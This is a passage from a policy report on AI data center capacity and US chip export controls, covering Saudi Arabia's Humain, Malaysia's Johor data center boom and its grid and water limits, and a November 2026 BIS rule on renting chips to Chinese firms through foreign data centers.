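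Amin announced the first delivery on December 29, less than six weeks after the approval, according to Saudi Gazette's *HUMAIN receives first shipment of latest NVIDIA AI chips* (2025). The Emirati ambassador did not report a first batch under the UAE's agreement until May 2026. Neither side gave the size of its shipment, which limits the comparison, but the Saudi delivery shows that a country in D:4 can get chips quickly when Washington wants it to.

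### What is running

The larger of Humain's two known clusters uses AMD chips. AMD (2026) announced on August 31 that its MI355X processors were running in Saudi Arabia and serving customers there and abroad. AMD did not give the cluster's size, but Middle East AI News reported that Amin said Humain would deploy 13,000 AMD chips during 2026. At 2.5 kilowatts each, they would draw about 33 MW.

The second cluster runs Humain's cloud on Nvidia's B300, a close relative of the GB300. Middle East AI News reported that the cluster was more than 90% utilized and that Humain wanted to reach about 35 MW by mid-2027. In October, Humain announced an 84 MW expansion. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) divides it into 14 MW of B300s, about 6,000 chips, from the last quarter of 2026, and 70 MW of Nvidia's next generation, Vera Rubin, in mid-2027. An unnamed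 American customer would take 50 MW of the Vera Rubin chips, and Humain's cloud would take the other 20 MW. The cloud's 20 MW and the 14 MW of B300s add up to 34 MW, so the October plan probably includes the 35 MW that Humain had already announced.

Humain also received racks of Qualcomm accelerators in February 2026, with 1,024 chips in the first phase (Ismail, 2026, *HUMAIN begins installing Qualcomm AI racks at data center*). These small chips, made for running trained models, add little to the total.

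| Stage | Humain's position in late 2026 | Approximate power |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | Targets for 2030 and 2034 | 1,900 MW, then over 6,000 MW |
| Licensed | Equivalent of 35,000 GB300s, approved in November 2025 | 88 MW |
| Delivered | First Nvidia shipment in December 2025, Qualcomm racks in February 2026, AMD chips by August | No public total |
| Operating, if the 2026 plans are complete by December | 13,000 AMD chips and 6,000 Nvidia B300s | Just under 50 MW |

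The last row is an upper estimate, because it assumes that Humain finishes everything it promised for the year. Even so, it is less than 3% of the 2030 target. Humain's American partners may hold other licenses for their own chips, since BIS doesn't publish individual licenses.

Humain is also behind its first timetable. In August 2025 it expected to open sites in Riyadh and Dammam in the second quarter of 2026, with up to 100 MW each, according to Bloomberg's *Saudi’s Humain to Open Data Centers With US Chips in 2026* (2025). The larger projects are at an early stage. MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026) reports that the two companies had begun building the first 100 MW at Oxagon by September 2026. In October Humain was still looking for a contractor for a 100 MW site in Riyadh, a job worth about $1 billion with an option to double the capacity, according to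 MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026).

So the license has not held Humain back. An MI355X has a TPP of about 60,000, the same as a GB300, so the 19,000 chips in the table would use a little over half of the approved quantity. Humain will need another license to fill AMD's next phase, which is due to start coming online in the second half of 2027. That phase is up to 250 MW, almost three times the power of all the chips in the November 2025 approval. The American customer for the Vera Rubin chips will also need a license, which it would not need in Malaysia.

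Money is the other limit. Hancock reports that PIF wants its companies to rely less on state money, and Humain is preparing to sell shares to the public by 2029. Epoch AI estimates that Stargate UAE will cost $37.9 billion per gigawatt. At that rate, 1.9 GW would cost about $72 billion.

### Electricity for a gigawatt

Saudi Arabia has the largest grid in the Gulf, with a summer peak of around 75 GW, roughly two and a half times the UAE's. If the reserve margin is 15%, the kingdom has about 86 GW of dependable capacity, and a 1 GW data center would cut the margin to 13.5%, which the grid could easily absorb. Humain's 6 GW would cut it to about 6.5%, or to 4.5% if cooling needs extra power, and the kingdom would have to build power plants to supply it.

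Saudi Arabia is already building gas plants for reasons other than data centers. Since 2023 the state power buyer has contracted for more than 10 GW of efficient gas plants, most of them due by about 2028. Many will replace old oil-fired units, so total capacity will grow by less than the new plants provide. As in the UAE, a data center would use plants that stand idle in winter, but in July and August it would compete with air conditioners for power.

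Summer is also when Saudi Arabia burns the most oil for electricity, which few other large economies still do. Crude oil alone supplies power stations with something like half a million barrels a day on average, and more in the hottest months. Oil is an expensive fuel for a data center. A 1 GW site uses about 7 TWh a year. An oil-fired plant that turns 35% of its fuel's heat into electricity would need 20 TWh of heat for that, and a barrel of crude contains about 1.7 megawatt-hours:

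20,000,000 MWh ÷ 1.7 MWh per barrel ≈ 12 million barrels a year, or 32,000 a day

At $70 a barrel, the kingdom could export that oil for more than $800 million, or nearly 12 cents for each kilowatt-hour the data center uses. Gulf industrial customers pay 3 to 5 cents. The low price that attracts foreign companies would then be a subsidy from the Saudi treasury, larger than what the customer saves by leaving the United States.

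The figures are more favorable for gas, since an efficient plant would need about 0.11 billion cubic feet a day to power the same site. But Saudi Arabia neither imports nor exports gas in any quantity, so the data center would compete for it with petrochemical plants and with the effort to replace oil with gas. New output from the Jafurah field should ease this competition over the next few years.

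Solar is the cheapest source, with winning bids below 2 cents per kilowatt-hour. The government wants renewables to supply half of the country's electricity by 2030 and has spoken of up to 130 GW of capacity. The country had about 10 GW at the end of 2025, so it would have to add well over 20 GW a year, and it will probably miss the target by a wide margin. But a data center needs only part of that capacity, and Saudi Arabia has the sun and empty land for several solar and battery plants like the one Masdar is building in Abu Dhabi to deliver a steady 1 GW.

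The kingdom may have more trouble getting power to the sites. On November 8, 2026, the National Infrastructure Fund, a state lender, agreed to lend Humain up to $667 million. About $293 million is for chips with a load of 25 MW, and $373 million is for substations, transmission lines and grid connections for up to 1 GW. Nexithon Technologies reads this as a bet that connections will become scarcer than chips. The loans also fit a simpler explanation, that connecting a gigawatt early is a cheap way to keep the option of filling it, since they come to almost $12 million per megawatt for chips and under $0.4 million per megawatt for the grid. They do not show that Humain has the money or the licenses to fill that capacity.

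### The American AI Exports Program

The American AI Exports Program, which President Trump created by executive order in July 2025, offers companies a different kind of help from a chip license. A group of companies proposes a package that covers chips and servers, cloud services, data systems, models, security measures and applications. The group names the countries it wants to sell to, says who will build, own and operate the data centers, and lists the federal support it wants. The Commerce Secretary chooses among the proposals in consultation with other departments.

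A chosen package can get diplomatic backing and government finance, such as loans, loan guarantees, political risk insurance and feasibility studies. EconoTimes' *Trump Administration Plans to Name Nvidia* (2026) notes that Commerce's rules make any assistance conditional. The order also requires packages to comply with export controls, so a package for Riyadh would still need a BIS license for its chips.

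Many companies have applied to the program, but it has been slow to start. By July 2026 it had 78 applications, three times what officials had expected, and they worried about having too few staff, according to IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026). The Commerce Department is setting up an office for the work, which the International Trade Administration's *National SI Center* (2026) describes as the main national gateway for such exports. (SI stands for "super intelligence", the administration's current term for AI.) In mid-November the department selected the first 33 packages. Companies could apply for help with specific foreign projects from November 30, according to a Chinese newswire item, 财联社's *美国启动AI出口计划 邀请企业提交海外销售方案* (2026). That stage was only days old in early December, so no country can have received much through the program, and Saudi Arabia's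 chips came through ordinary licenses.

*It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) argues that the program should serve American economic strategy, not simply approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. Humain, for example, had agreements with Nvidia, AMD, xAI and Amazon before Commerce had selected any package, so federal support for those deals would have gained the United States nothing new. The case for support has grown somewhat stronger since PIF began rationing its money, because a loan guarantee might now decide whether a Saudi project goes ahead.

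### Why Saudi Arabia has not received the UAE's treatment

American officials haven't explained why they left Saudi Arabia's export status unchanged when they promoted the UAE. Freifeld reported that the July notice justified the UAE's promotion by citing its defense partnership, its help in the war with Iran, decades of joint work against Iran and its allies, and its place as the largest US trading partner in the Middle East. BIS didn't say that Saudi Arabia did less in the war or trades less, though one could infer it. Breaking Defense (2026) describes the UAE as the first Arab state in A:5, so Saudi Arabia is in the same position as every other Arab country.

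Analysts offer several explanations for why Saudi Arabia's export status has not changed, and they cite China most often. *Renewed Indications of U.S.-Gulf AI Alignment*, from AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf, says that both US political parties worry about Chinese influence in the region. Saudi Arabia has agreements with China on the transfer of defense technology, and Aramco has spoken openly about using models from China's DeepSeek, according to Fortune. Humain's promise to avoid Huawei does not bind Aramco, its second-largest owner. But running a DeepSeek model gives no chips to China, and G42's past ties to Chinese companies were at least as awkward. G42's break with Huawei came with visible changes, including a Microsoft executive on its board and a monitoring system for its chips. Humain has made a similar promise but did not have to undo any existing arrangements.

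AGSI also describes the UAE as the region's leader in AI, and says Saudi plans were more modest and aimed at domestic uses, at least until 2025. This may better explain why Saudi Arabia's export status hasn't changed. The UAE wanted 500,000 chips a year, and a separate license for each order would have been a real obstacle. Humain hasn't yet installed 35,000, so it has had less reason to press for a change of status. If that is right, Saudi pressure for a change should grow in 2027.

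Mohammed Soliman of the advisory firm McLarty Associates thinks Humain is already preparing for a deal like G42's. He told Hancock that Humain wants outside investors partly for that reason and partly to pay for construction. But the need for cash alone could explain the search for investors. If Washington asked Humain to become an American company, as it has asked G42, a stock market listing would probably not be enough, because PIF and Aramco own nearly all of Humain and the Saudi state controls both.

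## Malaysia's Johor state: fast building, grid limits and Chinese customers

Malaysia has built far more data center capacity than Saudi Arabia, without a chip agreement with Washington. Its data centers drew 1,102 MW in April 2026, according to *Malaysia's data centres using only half of approved power, water capacity* (Choy, 2026). That is more than twice the official capacity of all Saudi data centers at the start of the year. Most of Malaysia's data centers are in Johor, the state at the southern tip of the Malay peninsula, across a narrow strait from Singapore.

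### How Singapore's limits helped Johor

Singapore accepted no new data centers from 2019 to 2022 because a decade of building had strained its land, water and electricity. Companies that wanted to serve customers there built across the strait in Johor. The extra 50 kilometers or so of fiber add about half a millisecond to a round trip, which hardly matters even for live voice. AsiaOne's *Malaysia's resource anxiety tests Asia's fastest data centre build-out* (2026), a Reuters report, puts Johor's gain from the moratorium at $35 billion, from Amazon, Microsoft, Tencent, Alibaba and others.

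The boom sped up after the moratorium ended. Malaysia attracted more than $10 billion of data center investment in 2023 and about three times as much in 2024, Fortune (2025) reported. The moratorium doesn't explain that growth, but Johor also had cheaper land than Singapore and affordable power, and the national government added tax breaks. AMRO, an organization that monitors East Asian economies, describes allowances of up to 100% of capital spending, or a special tax rate of 10% or 15%, in *Data Center Boom in Malaysia* (2026).

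Fast grid connection was another attraction. Tenaga Nasional, the state utility, promised in October 2026 to connect approved data centers within a year, according to The Star's *TNB pledges to connect approved data centres to the grid* (2026). Connecting a 100 MW site in the United States takes about two years. The promise covers only approved projects, so the full wait, including approval, is longer.

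Chips were also easy to get. BIS extended its controls to the Gulf in October 2023 but not to Malaysia, so for the next three years exporters could ship advanced AI chips to Johor without a license unless the buyer had a Chinese parent. Chinese companies could still rent chips that someone else owned. Rajah & Tann Asia, a law firm, observed in *Rise of Johor as Data Centre Hub* (2024) that rivalry between the United States and China was pushing companies from both sides into Southeast Asia, particularly Johor.

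### How much capacity there is

Published figures for Malaysian capacity differ by a factor of more than 20, mostly because they count different things. The property consultancy JLL counts what developers have built. According to Newpages' *Malaysia's data center capacity set to double by end-2026* (2026), JLL estimated that 1,025 MW was in operation across Malaysia at the end of 2025 and expected about 2,100 MW by the end of 2026, with 1,500 MW under construction in Johor. Tenaga counts the maximum demand in its supply contracts, which a data center may take years to reach. Bernama, the national news agency, reported those totals in July 2026, and its *TNB* added the projects still in planning. *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) gives the largest official figure for approved projects, quoting the trade minister, Johari Ghani.

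| What the figure counts | Area | MW | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power drawn | Malaysia | 1,102 | April 2026 | Choy |
| Operating capacity | Johor | about 875 | July 2026 | JLL, in AsiaOne |
| Under construction | Johor | 1,500 | 2026 | JLL, in Newpages |
| Operating, under construction and planned | Johor | 7,000 | July 2026 | JLL, in AsiaOne |
| Contracted maximum, 36 finished sites | Tenaga's customers | 4,500 | March 2026 | Bernama |
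| Contracted maximum, 23 sites under construction | Tenaga's customers | 3,800 | July 2026 | Bernama |
| 79 projects in planning | Tenaga's customers | 25,600 | 2026 | Bernama |
| Maximum demand of all 117 approved data centers | Malaysia | 23,500 | November 2026 | Mustaffa |

JLL described the 7,000 MW pipeline as an eightfold increase, which implies a base of 875 MW. Fortune reported that Johor had more than 1,500 MW in 2024, up from 10 MW three years earlier, but the higher figure probably includes sites that were still under construction. Only 55 of the 117 approved data centers were operating in November 2026, according to *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026).

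Much of the planned capacity may never be built. In November 2025 the government warned that some operators were probably applying for power speculatively, without committed customers (Choy, 2025, *Data centres consume only about half of declared power capacity*). A former manager of a Malaysian project told Mustaffa that operators sign for large amounts of electricity early to fix the price, and that the profit if demand arrives can exceed the penalty if it doesn't. The former manager also said that operators might have reserved half of that capacity for Chinese clients.

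### What the commitments would do to the grid

Peninsular Malaysia has its own grid, separate from the Malaysian states on Borneo. Its peak demand is 21.3 GW in 2026, and the energy ministry expects 33.5 GW by 2035. Tenaga has signed supply agreements with the finished sites and those under construction for 8.3 GW in total:

share of peak = 8.3 GW ÷ 21.3 GW ≈ 39%

This overstates the share by about a third, because adding the data centers would also raise the peak. The current peak of 21.3 GW already includes about 1.1 GW of their load, so the rest of the peninsula needs about 20.2 GW. If the data centers drew their full 8.3 GW, the peak would be 28.5 GW and their share would be 29%.

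The data centers may not draw that much power. According to Choy, operating sites used 54% of their approved maximum in April. That maximum was 2,050 MW, less than half of Tenaga's 4.5 GW for finished sites. The 2,050 MW is probably what the sites may draw while they are still filling up. The government wants data centers to reach 85% of the demand they declare, so that Tenaga does not build plants and lines that stand idle.

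Whether the grid could cope depends on its reserve margin. The peninsula entered the boom with a large surplus, roughly 30% or more in the early 2020s. The last column below assumes that the margin is now 25%, which means 26.6 GW of dependable capacity, and that nobody adds power plants or other customers:

| Data centers' draw | Load | Peninsular peak | Share of peak | Reserve margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
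| April 2026 | 1.1 GW | 21.3 GW | 5% | 25% |
| Half of the 8.3 GW | 4.15 GW | 24.4 GW | 17% | 9% |
| 85% | 7.1 GW | 27.3 GW | 26% | −2% |
| All of it | 8.3 GW | 28.5 GW | 29% | −7% |

So the peninsula could probably supply the signed contracts at today's rate of use, with a thin margin, but not at the rate the government is asking for. The ministry's own forecast has peak demand reaching about 28.7 GW in 2032, close to the last row. Keeping a 25% margin at that peak would require another 9 GW of capacity. In September 2026, officials gave the same figure for the gas-fired capacity they still had to find by 2032, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysian data centres guzzle more power as temperatures soar* (2026). The figures match partly by chance, because the peninsula also has to replace old plants.

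Zulkifli (2026), in *Bekalan tenaga negara stabil di sebalik lonjakan pusat data*, reported on November 30 that electricity supply would be sufficient for the next two years. The ministry expects data centers to take about 2.5 GW in 2027, or 11% of a 22.5 GW demand (The Straits Times, *Data centres to double Malaysian electricity demand by 2050*, 2026). That is more than double their load in April, but well within the surplus.

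Official forecasts for later years are harder to reconcile. In July the ministry expected data centers to use 73,274 gigawatt-hours in 2035, about a third of the country's electricity, according to Ikram and Achariam (2026). That is an average of 8.4 GW. In November it forecast that they would use 21% of 49.8 GW in 2050, or 10.5 GW. Either the ministry thinks growth will nearly stop after 2035, or it lowered its expectations between July and November. It also has a target of 20.9 GW of data center capacity by 2040, according to Focus Malaysia's *Western data centre shift fuels Malaysia’s utility demand*. That is almost as much as the peninsula's current peak demand, and it fits the November forecast only if data centers keep using about half the power they request.

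### Gas, coal and transmission

Coal and gas generate more than 80% of Peninsular Malaysia's electricity. The government has pledged to build no new coal plants and is considering replacing some existing ones with nuclear power, but not before 2040. Malaysia's large hydroelectric dams are in Sarawak, on Borneo, and the peninsula has little access to them. That leaves solar and gas for new generation in the 2030s. *Malaysia's gas-guzzling data centre boom clashes with its clean energy goals* (Daniele, 2026) describes data centers that are already relying more on gas.

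The government is also keeping old plants open to gain time. In early 2025 the energy minister, Fadillah Yusof, told parliament that several power stations would run past their planned closing dates, Malay Mail (2025) reported. He also promised new capacity that could be built quickly for 2026 and 2027, including open-cycle gas turbines. These are faster to build because they lack the second stage that makes steam from exhaust heat in more efficient plants. But they burn perhaps 50% more fuel per kilowatt-hour, so they suit a few hours of peak demand better than a data center that runs all night.

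The research firm BMI expects Johor's new data centers to need about 30 terawatt-hours a year by 2031, or 18% of the peninsula's supply, up from 6% in 2026. According to Xinhua's *Malaysia data center boom to strain electricity supply* (2026), BMI calculates that the additional demand would absorb more than 90% of the growth in the peninsula's generation, leaving the rest for factories and households.

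Wood Mackenzie seems to expect Johor's data centers to use much less electricity than BMI does. It forecasts that they could account for about 40% of the state's electricity demand by 2035, according to *Johor's power grid faces mounting strain as data centre pipeline expands* (Hsiao, 2026). If they used BMI's 30 TWh, a 40% share would require everyone else in Johor to use 45 TWh. That is more than a quarter of Peninsular Malaysia's supply, for a state with about a seventh of the peninsula's people.

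BMI thinks grid connections could limit new data centers more than the supply of power plants does, because substations and lines in the main data center districts are filling up. Tenaga plans to spend 43 billion ringgit (about $10.5 billion) on its grid, but major grid projects take five to ten years. Tenaga can keep its promise to connect data centers within a year where a substation has room, but once the substations are full, it will have to refuse new sites or miss that deadline.

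### What large users pay

Malaysia reorganized its electricity tariff in July 2025. Businesses now pay according to the voltage at which they connect, with separate charges for energy, generating capacity and the network. Large data centers connect at the highest voltages, and the change probably raised their bills by 10% to 15%.

All of Tenaga's data center customers are on "take-or-pay" terms for their first five years, according to *Data centre demand to energise TNB growth*. They pay for an agreed amount of electricity whether or not they use it, which protects the utility if a tenant fails to appear. After five years, that risk returns to Tenaga and its other customers, although power plants and transmission lines last for decades.

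In November 2026 the government announced a separate wholesale electricity market for data centers and other large users, to protect supply for households and factories. A data center in such a market would buy from generators at a price that rises when power is short, so it would bear the cost of its own demand. But if both markets draw on the same plants and the same gas, a shortage in one will affect the other. Households will be much better protected if large users have to pay for new plants.

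### Water and the ban on Tier 1 and Tier 2 sites

Johor stopped approving Tier 1 and Tier 2 data centers in November 2025 because of their water use. State officials said such a site could use up to 50 million liters a day, up to 200 times as much as a Tier 3 or Tier 4 site (The Star, *Malaysia’s data centre hub tightens approvals on water worries*, 2025).

The figures are puzzling. Data center tiers normally describe how well a site copes with equipment failures, not how it is cooled. According to Choy, all of Malaysia's operating data centers together used 28.7 million liters of water a day in January 2026, so a single site using 50 million would have used more than all of them combined. At 0.67 kilowatt-hours of heat per liter evaporated, 50 million liters a day would cool about 1.4 GW. Large cloud companies usually build to Tier 3 or better, so the ban probably stopped few serious projects.

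The concern about water is still reasonable. A gigawatt site cooled only by evaporation would use about 36 million liters a day, so the national figure suggests that Malaysian sites rely heavily on evaporation. If they continued to, the 8.3 GW under contract would need about 300 million liters a day.

Rules on where data centers get their water could matter more than the ban on new Tier 1 and Tier 2 centers. W.Media's *Johor stops approving Tier 1 and Tier 2 data centers* (2025) describes several Johor campuses that already cool with reclaimed wastewater, through a system modeled on Singapore's. The Chinese operator ZDATA told Reuters that its Johor site uses only treated wastewater. Japan's NTT is installing closed-circuit cooling, which will draw more power from a strained grid.

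### Vetting, refusals and protests

Johor's government set up a committee in June 2024, well before the first protests, to vet data centers. Malay Mail (2024) reported that the committee refused four of 14 applications in its first five months. Some applicants had chosen places without adequate utilities, where a data center could have strained the local water supply. In November 2024, the national government issued planning guidelines for choosing, approving and running sites.

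Johor had approved 51 data center projects by late 2025. By then, it allowed data centers only in designated industrial zones, and applications had to pass five levels of review, from a first screening to the local council. Developers must also show where their electricity will come from, and renewable supply is increasingly a condition of approval. BMI describes a stricter requirement, that operators show they have access to their own power and water before they connect to the grid. If strictly applied, such a rule would remove much of Johor's advantage over an American site with its own turbines.

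In February 2026, residents in the south of the state protested against a data center complex, the first such protests in Malaysia. Homeowners in Iskandar Puteri, a planned city near the Singapore border, complain of noise and high-voltage pylons, and some are thinking of selling, according to AsiaOne's *Johor's data centre surge unsettles Iskandar Puteri residents, some consider selling homes* (2026). Companies that left the United States to escape this kind of dispute now face it in Johor too. So far, local opposition has changed the conditions for building more than it has stopped construction.

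Some investment may move elsewhere. Nicholas Tuan of the property firm Savills told Reuters that developers were asking more about Thailand, where larger campuses are going up. He still rated Johor among the most stable places in the region for infrastructure and government support.

### Who uses the capacity

American cloud companies are among the largest investors. Google plans to spend $15 billion in Malaysia over the next two years, and Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle have also committed large sums. Focus Malaysia reports that the Malaysian developer YTL Power has doubled its planned campus at Kulai, in Johor, from 600 MW to 1.2 GW because of demand from Western operators.

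Some Chinese companies, such as ZDATA, run their own data centers in Johor, and others rent space or computing power there. The New York Times reported that a subsidiary of the chip buyer Megaspeed, which BIS blacklisted in November 2026, operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba in a YTL building in Johor. YTL was expanding for Western customers at the same time.

Nobody publishes how much of Johor's data center capacity American and Chinese customers each use, and investment figures are a poor substitute because a Singaporean developer can build for a Chinese tenant. The United States was Malaysia's largest foreign investor in the first nine months of 2026, with about 60 billion ringgit of approved projects, ahead of China and Singapore with around 38 billion each. DayOne, a developer based in Singapore, began as the international arm of the Chinese data center company GDS and has raised 30 billion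 ringgit for Johor, according to Hsiao (2026), in *DayOne doubles Johor data center financing to MYR30 billion*.

Much of this capacity serves customers in the region, and the alternative to Johor was usually Singapore, so it is not American offshoring. The Chinese share is closer to ordinary offshoring, but from China, where companies had enough sites but could not legally get the chips. Johor shows that a middle-income country can connect a gigawatt of data centers in a few years. It is weaker evidence that American companies will move work there instead of doing it at home.

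### Malaysia's permit rule and its promises to Washington

Since July 2025, anyone who exports, transships or sends advanced American AI chips through Malaysia has needed a permit under the country's Strategic Trade Act and has had to notify the government at least 30 days in advance. The rule was aimed at smuggling and gave officials a Malaysian law to enforce against someone who unloads servers in Johor and sends them on to Shenzhen. It did not apply when a customer in Shenzhen remotely used chips that stayed in a Johor data center.

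Malaysia made broader promises in a trade agreement that Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim and President Trump signed in October 2025. It agreed to cooperate with US export controls and to keep companies from undermining them, and it expected to buy about $150 billion of American semiconductors, aircraft parts and data center equipment. In February 2026, the US Supreme Court struck down the emergency tariffs behind the agreement. The ruling left the US with less leverage over Malaysia's trade, but the US can still restrict Malaysia's supply of chips.

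That supply seems to be reason enough for Malaysia to cooperate. *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) cites banking executives who said that about half of the financing deals for upcoming data centers were on hold in mid-November 2026, when new American chip controls were still only a possibility. BIS announced its license requirements a few days later, and the trade minister told operators to comply, as AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reported the day the rule took effect. A few days after that, his ministry had the investment authority advise every data center not to host or serve the companies on the new American blacklist. The notice was only advice, because a US blacklist has no force in Malaysian law. But an operator that ignores the notice faces a stronger threat than most Malaysian fines,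 because it risks losing access to Nvidia's chips.

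## The November 2026 rule on renting chips through foreign data centers

Chinese companies could legally use advanced American chips in Johor as long as they rented them. On November 19, 2026, BIS began requiring licenses for chips in foreign data centers that supply Chinese companies with large amounts of computing power. The rule also requires most non-American buyers in Malaysia and four other countries to get licenses, so it affects who will own the data centers there.

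### Why renting needed no license

In October 2008 a company asked the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) whether its regulations covered cloud computing, in which customers run programs on someone else's computers over the internet. BIS (2009) replied that they did not, because the provider sends the customer no controlled goods, software or technology, and that the provider did not have to ask about a customer's nationality. A provider still needed a license to send controlled software or unpublished manuals along with the service. An American provider also needed one if it knew that its service would directly help anyone make chemical or biological weapons, or help certain countries make missiles.

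The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) later got a similar question about software that customers use on the seller's server without downloading it. Its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) says that nobody has exported the software, because it stays on the server while the foreign user sends in data and gets results back.

Both opinions depend on what the provider sends abroad, regardless of how much computing power the customer gets. Ignoring computing power mattered little when customers rented a few servers. By the mid-2020s, a Chinese company could rent thousands of AI chips in Malaysia, train a model on them and send the weights home over the internet without moving the chips.

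### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed, a Singapore company, provides Chinese companies with computing power from chips in Southeast Asian data centers, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press report. Renting out the chips was legal, but US officials suspect the company of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia and says some of the chips may have gone to China. Megaspeed says its business is "legitimate and lawful", and no court has ruled on the allegation.

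If the $12 billion figure is right, Megaspeed was one of the largest chip buyers in the region. At $50,000 a chip, $12 billion would buy 240,000 chips. Those chips would need roughly 400 to 600 MW, up to about half of what all of Malaysia's data centers drew in April 2026. The figure may include orders that Nvidia never filled.

According to a timeline that the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) published on November 16, Commerce opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American agents and Singaporean police inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation, which continues.

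Singapore's police investigated suspected false declarations about server purchases. They found insufficient evidence that Megaspeed's former chief executive had committed an offense but warned her for knowingly giving inaccurate information about her role, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). They are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people.

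If Megaspeed shipped chips to China, it broke rules that were already in force, and the government's problem was enforcement. If it only rented them out, US export rules didn't forbid this. The November rule covers both cases with separate license requirements.

### The May 2026 guidance

Some Chinese companies had also been buying chips through foreign subsidiaries. By not enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security had created doubt about whether these purchases needed a license. Its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated May 31, confirmed that they had needed one since November 2023.

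Chris McGuire, the former Biden official, called the episode "a HUGE problem". Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China* (2026) cites an unnamed source who thought subsidiaries had probably bought hundreds of thousands of chips. Even 200,000 recent chips would need about 500 MW, a large part of the region's capacity. Purchases on that scale are possible, but one anonymous estimate is weak evidence for them.

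Tom's Hardware describes the purchases as legal, while the guidance implies that they never were. Liu's *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* (2026) reports that lawyers considered the guidance more a clarification than a new restriction. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* (2026) points out that exporters are strictly liable here, so BIS could punish a sale to a Chinese-owned company even if the seller didn't know who owned it.

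BIS was more lenient with data centers. It told "bona fide" operators that, "until further notice", the guidance did not require them to stop using the chips they had. Hogan Lovells takes this to include chips that arrived without a valid license. The guidance discouraged new purchases but did not restrict renting, so a Chinese company that couldn't get a license for 10,000 chips in Johor could still pay a Singaporean company to buy the chips and rent them out to it.

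### What the November rule controls

BIS still doesn't call renting an export, but it controls shipments of chips according to how the data center will use them. An exporter needs a license if it has "knowledge" that the chips are going to a data center in any country that will provide a significant volume of computing power to companies based in an arms-embargoed country or Macau. The law firm Wiley Rein concludes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that this narrows the 2009 position considerably without fully overturning it.

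Data centers inside the United States appear to fall outside the rule, because nobody exports their chips. A Chinese lab could apparently still rent chips in Virginia. The House of Representatives has passed a bill by Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, that would extend export controls to remote access itself.

In export law, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller can't escape liability by ignoring obvious signs. A seller has a defense if a customer skillfully deceived it, but it wouldn't have that defense if it had sold chips directly to a Chinese-owned company. BIS requires data centers, chip factories and exporters to do "robust due diligence" on their customers, including on who indirectly owns them.

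The rule bases a company's nationality on where it or its ultimate parent is headquartered. A Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba therefore counts as Chinese, but a startup that Chinese founders set up in Singapore doesn't if it has no parent in China. This gives some Chinese startups a reason to move abroad, and data centers will have to judge whether a new headquarters is genuine. Renting through a reseller doesn't avoid the rule, because it also covers indirect access.

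The rule also applies after the chips are delivered, and this is where BIS comes closest to regulating the rental itself. Suppose an operator in Johor buys chips for a Japanese customer, the customer leaves, and a Chinese lab wants to take over the capacity. The operator now needs a license even though the chips stay where they are, because BIS treats the change of use as an in-country transfer. Morrison Foerster notes that this applies even to an owner who had no part in the original sale.

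An operator also cannot rely on the usual exception for foreign-made products with only a small share of American content. BIS has removed that exception for this use, so building the chips into a foreign server does not exempt them.

BIS will review applications case by case, so it may approve some Chinese tenants. That gives officials the same kind of bargaining power they had over the UAE when they approved each order separately.

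### How much computing crosses the threshold

A "significant volume" is anything above 12 million TPP, added up over all the chips involved. For the H100 and the GB300:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

12,000,000 ÷ 60,000 = 200 GB300s

The power needed at the threshold has fallen with each generation of chips:

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips at the threshold | Power per chip, with cooling | Total power |
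|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | about 5,000 | 2,400 | 1.0 kW | 2.4 MW |
| H100 (2022) | about 15,800 | 760 | 1.6 kW | 1.2 MW |
| GB300 | about 60,000 | 200 | 2.5 kW | 0.5 MW |

Two hundred GB300s fit in three racks. A one-gigawatt site would have about 2,000 times as many, so Chinese companies could rent only a tiny part of it before its operator needed a license. At the late-November price of $7.19 an hour for a B300, renting 200 chips for a year would cost about $12.6 million, a modest amount for an AI lab.

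Two years ago, a lab could have done serious work within the threshold. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, which calculate about as fast as H100s. The main training run took about two months, and 760 of the chips could have done it in about five. But V3 has 671 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, and Z.AI's planned GLM-5.5 has roughly 3 trillion. A lab that wants to keep up with current models needs far more chips than it can rent under the rule without a license.

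It is less clear whose chips count toward the total. Wiley Rein describes the threshold as computing power supplied to "an entity", which suggests a separate allowance for each customer. Morrison Foerster describes it as total access at a data center. If BIS adds up the computing power of all Chinese customers, three labs with 80 GB300s each would cross the threshold, though none would alone. Morrison Foerster lists the threshold and the way BIS adds up computing power among the main issues for companies to raise in public comments.

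BIS counts "linked data centers" together, meaning those that share resources, balance their workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. An operator therefore can't avoid the rule by spreading a customer's computing across several linked sites. Four such sites with 60 GB300s each for Chinese customers would together exceed the threshold. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

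A Chinese company could still rent 190 chips from each of ten unconnected operators, because the threshold applies to data centers and not to a customer's total. Chips split up this way would be of little use for training one large model but quite useful for bulk inference. So the threshold restricts training more tightly than inference, although BIS says it is worried about both.

### Recommendation systems and existing customers

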